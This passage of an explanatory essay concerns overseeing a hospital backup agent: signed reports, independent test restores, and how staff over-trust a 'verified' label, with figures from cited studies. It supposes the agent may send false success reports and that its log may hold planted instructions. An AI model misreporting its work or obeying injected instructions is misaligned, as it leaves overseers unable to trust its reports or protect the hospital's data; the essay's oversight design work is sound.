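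If the file is still empty, the collector calls the administrator at about 04:55, which leaves her three hours to make a new copy. She doesn't yet know what went wrong with the agent, so she runs the backup tool herself and has the test machine restore the result. Asking the agent whether it is sure would give her another statement from the source she already doubts.

If a test restore of the agent's original file succeeds, the storage system's figures are wrong, and she can't rely on them for the other ten databases. In both cases she keeps the two signed statements, because the vendor needs them to find the fault and the hospital may need them if the vendor denies the fault. If the agent's log contains planted instructions, she also informs the security team.

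### When people take "verified" to mean "true"

Critics could object that the collector's work makes false reports more dangerous, because people will believe a message marked "verified". The bank study by Schechter and colleagues provides some support for this. Banks had told customers that it was safe to enter their password if they recognised their picture, although an attacker could intercept the picture and display it. One participant said he had ignored the browser's warning because he then saw the right picture.

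The programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues also trusted a check to cover more than it did, even though the instructions had explained its limits. But neither study tested signatures on agents' reports. Dhanorkar and colleagues note that research on human oversight consists mostly of artificial checking tasks and conceptual arguments, so nobody knows how large the effect would be for an administrator who reads such reports every night.

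The objection is a good reason not to use the word "verified" on its own. The dashboard should instead say "sent by the backup agent", which is what the signature proves, and add "contents not yet checked". It should also reserve green for claims that independent evidence supports. Hiding the signature result altogether would be worse, because the administrator would then have to judge messages by their style, which an intruder can copy.

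Better wording may not be enough, so the hospital should test its staff, for example by occasionally sending the administrator a signed practice report with a false claim and seeing whether she acts on it. In the programming study, participants saw how their first three solutions had done before they started the next three, and the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain some of that. The benefit of seeing a failure may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, and only six people contributed to the second figure.

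Practice reports would have to be rare, or they would become another source of false alarms, and they must never trigger real deletions. The hospital should also keep the rule that no old copy is deleted until a newer one has passed a test restore, because that rule protects the data even when the administrator misreads the screen.
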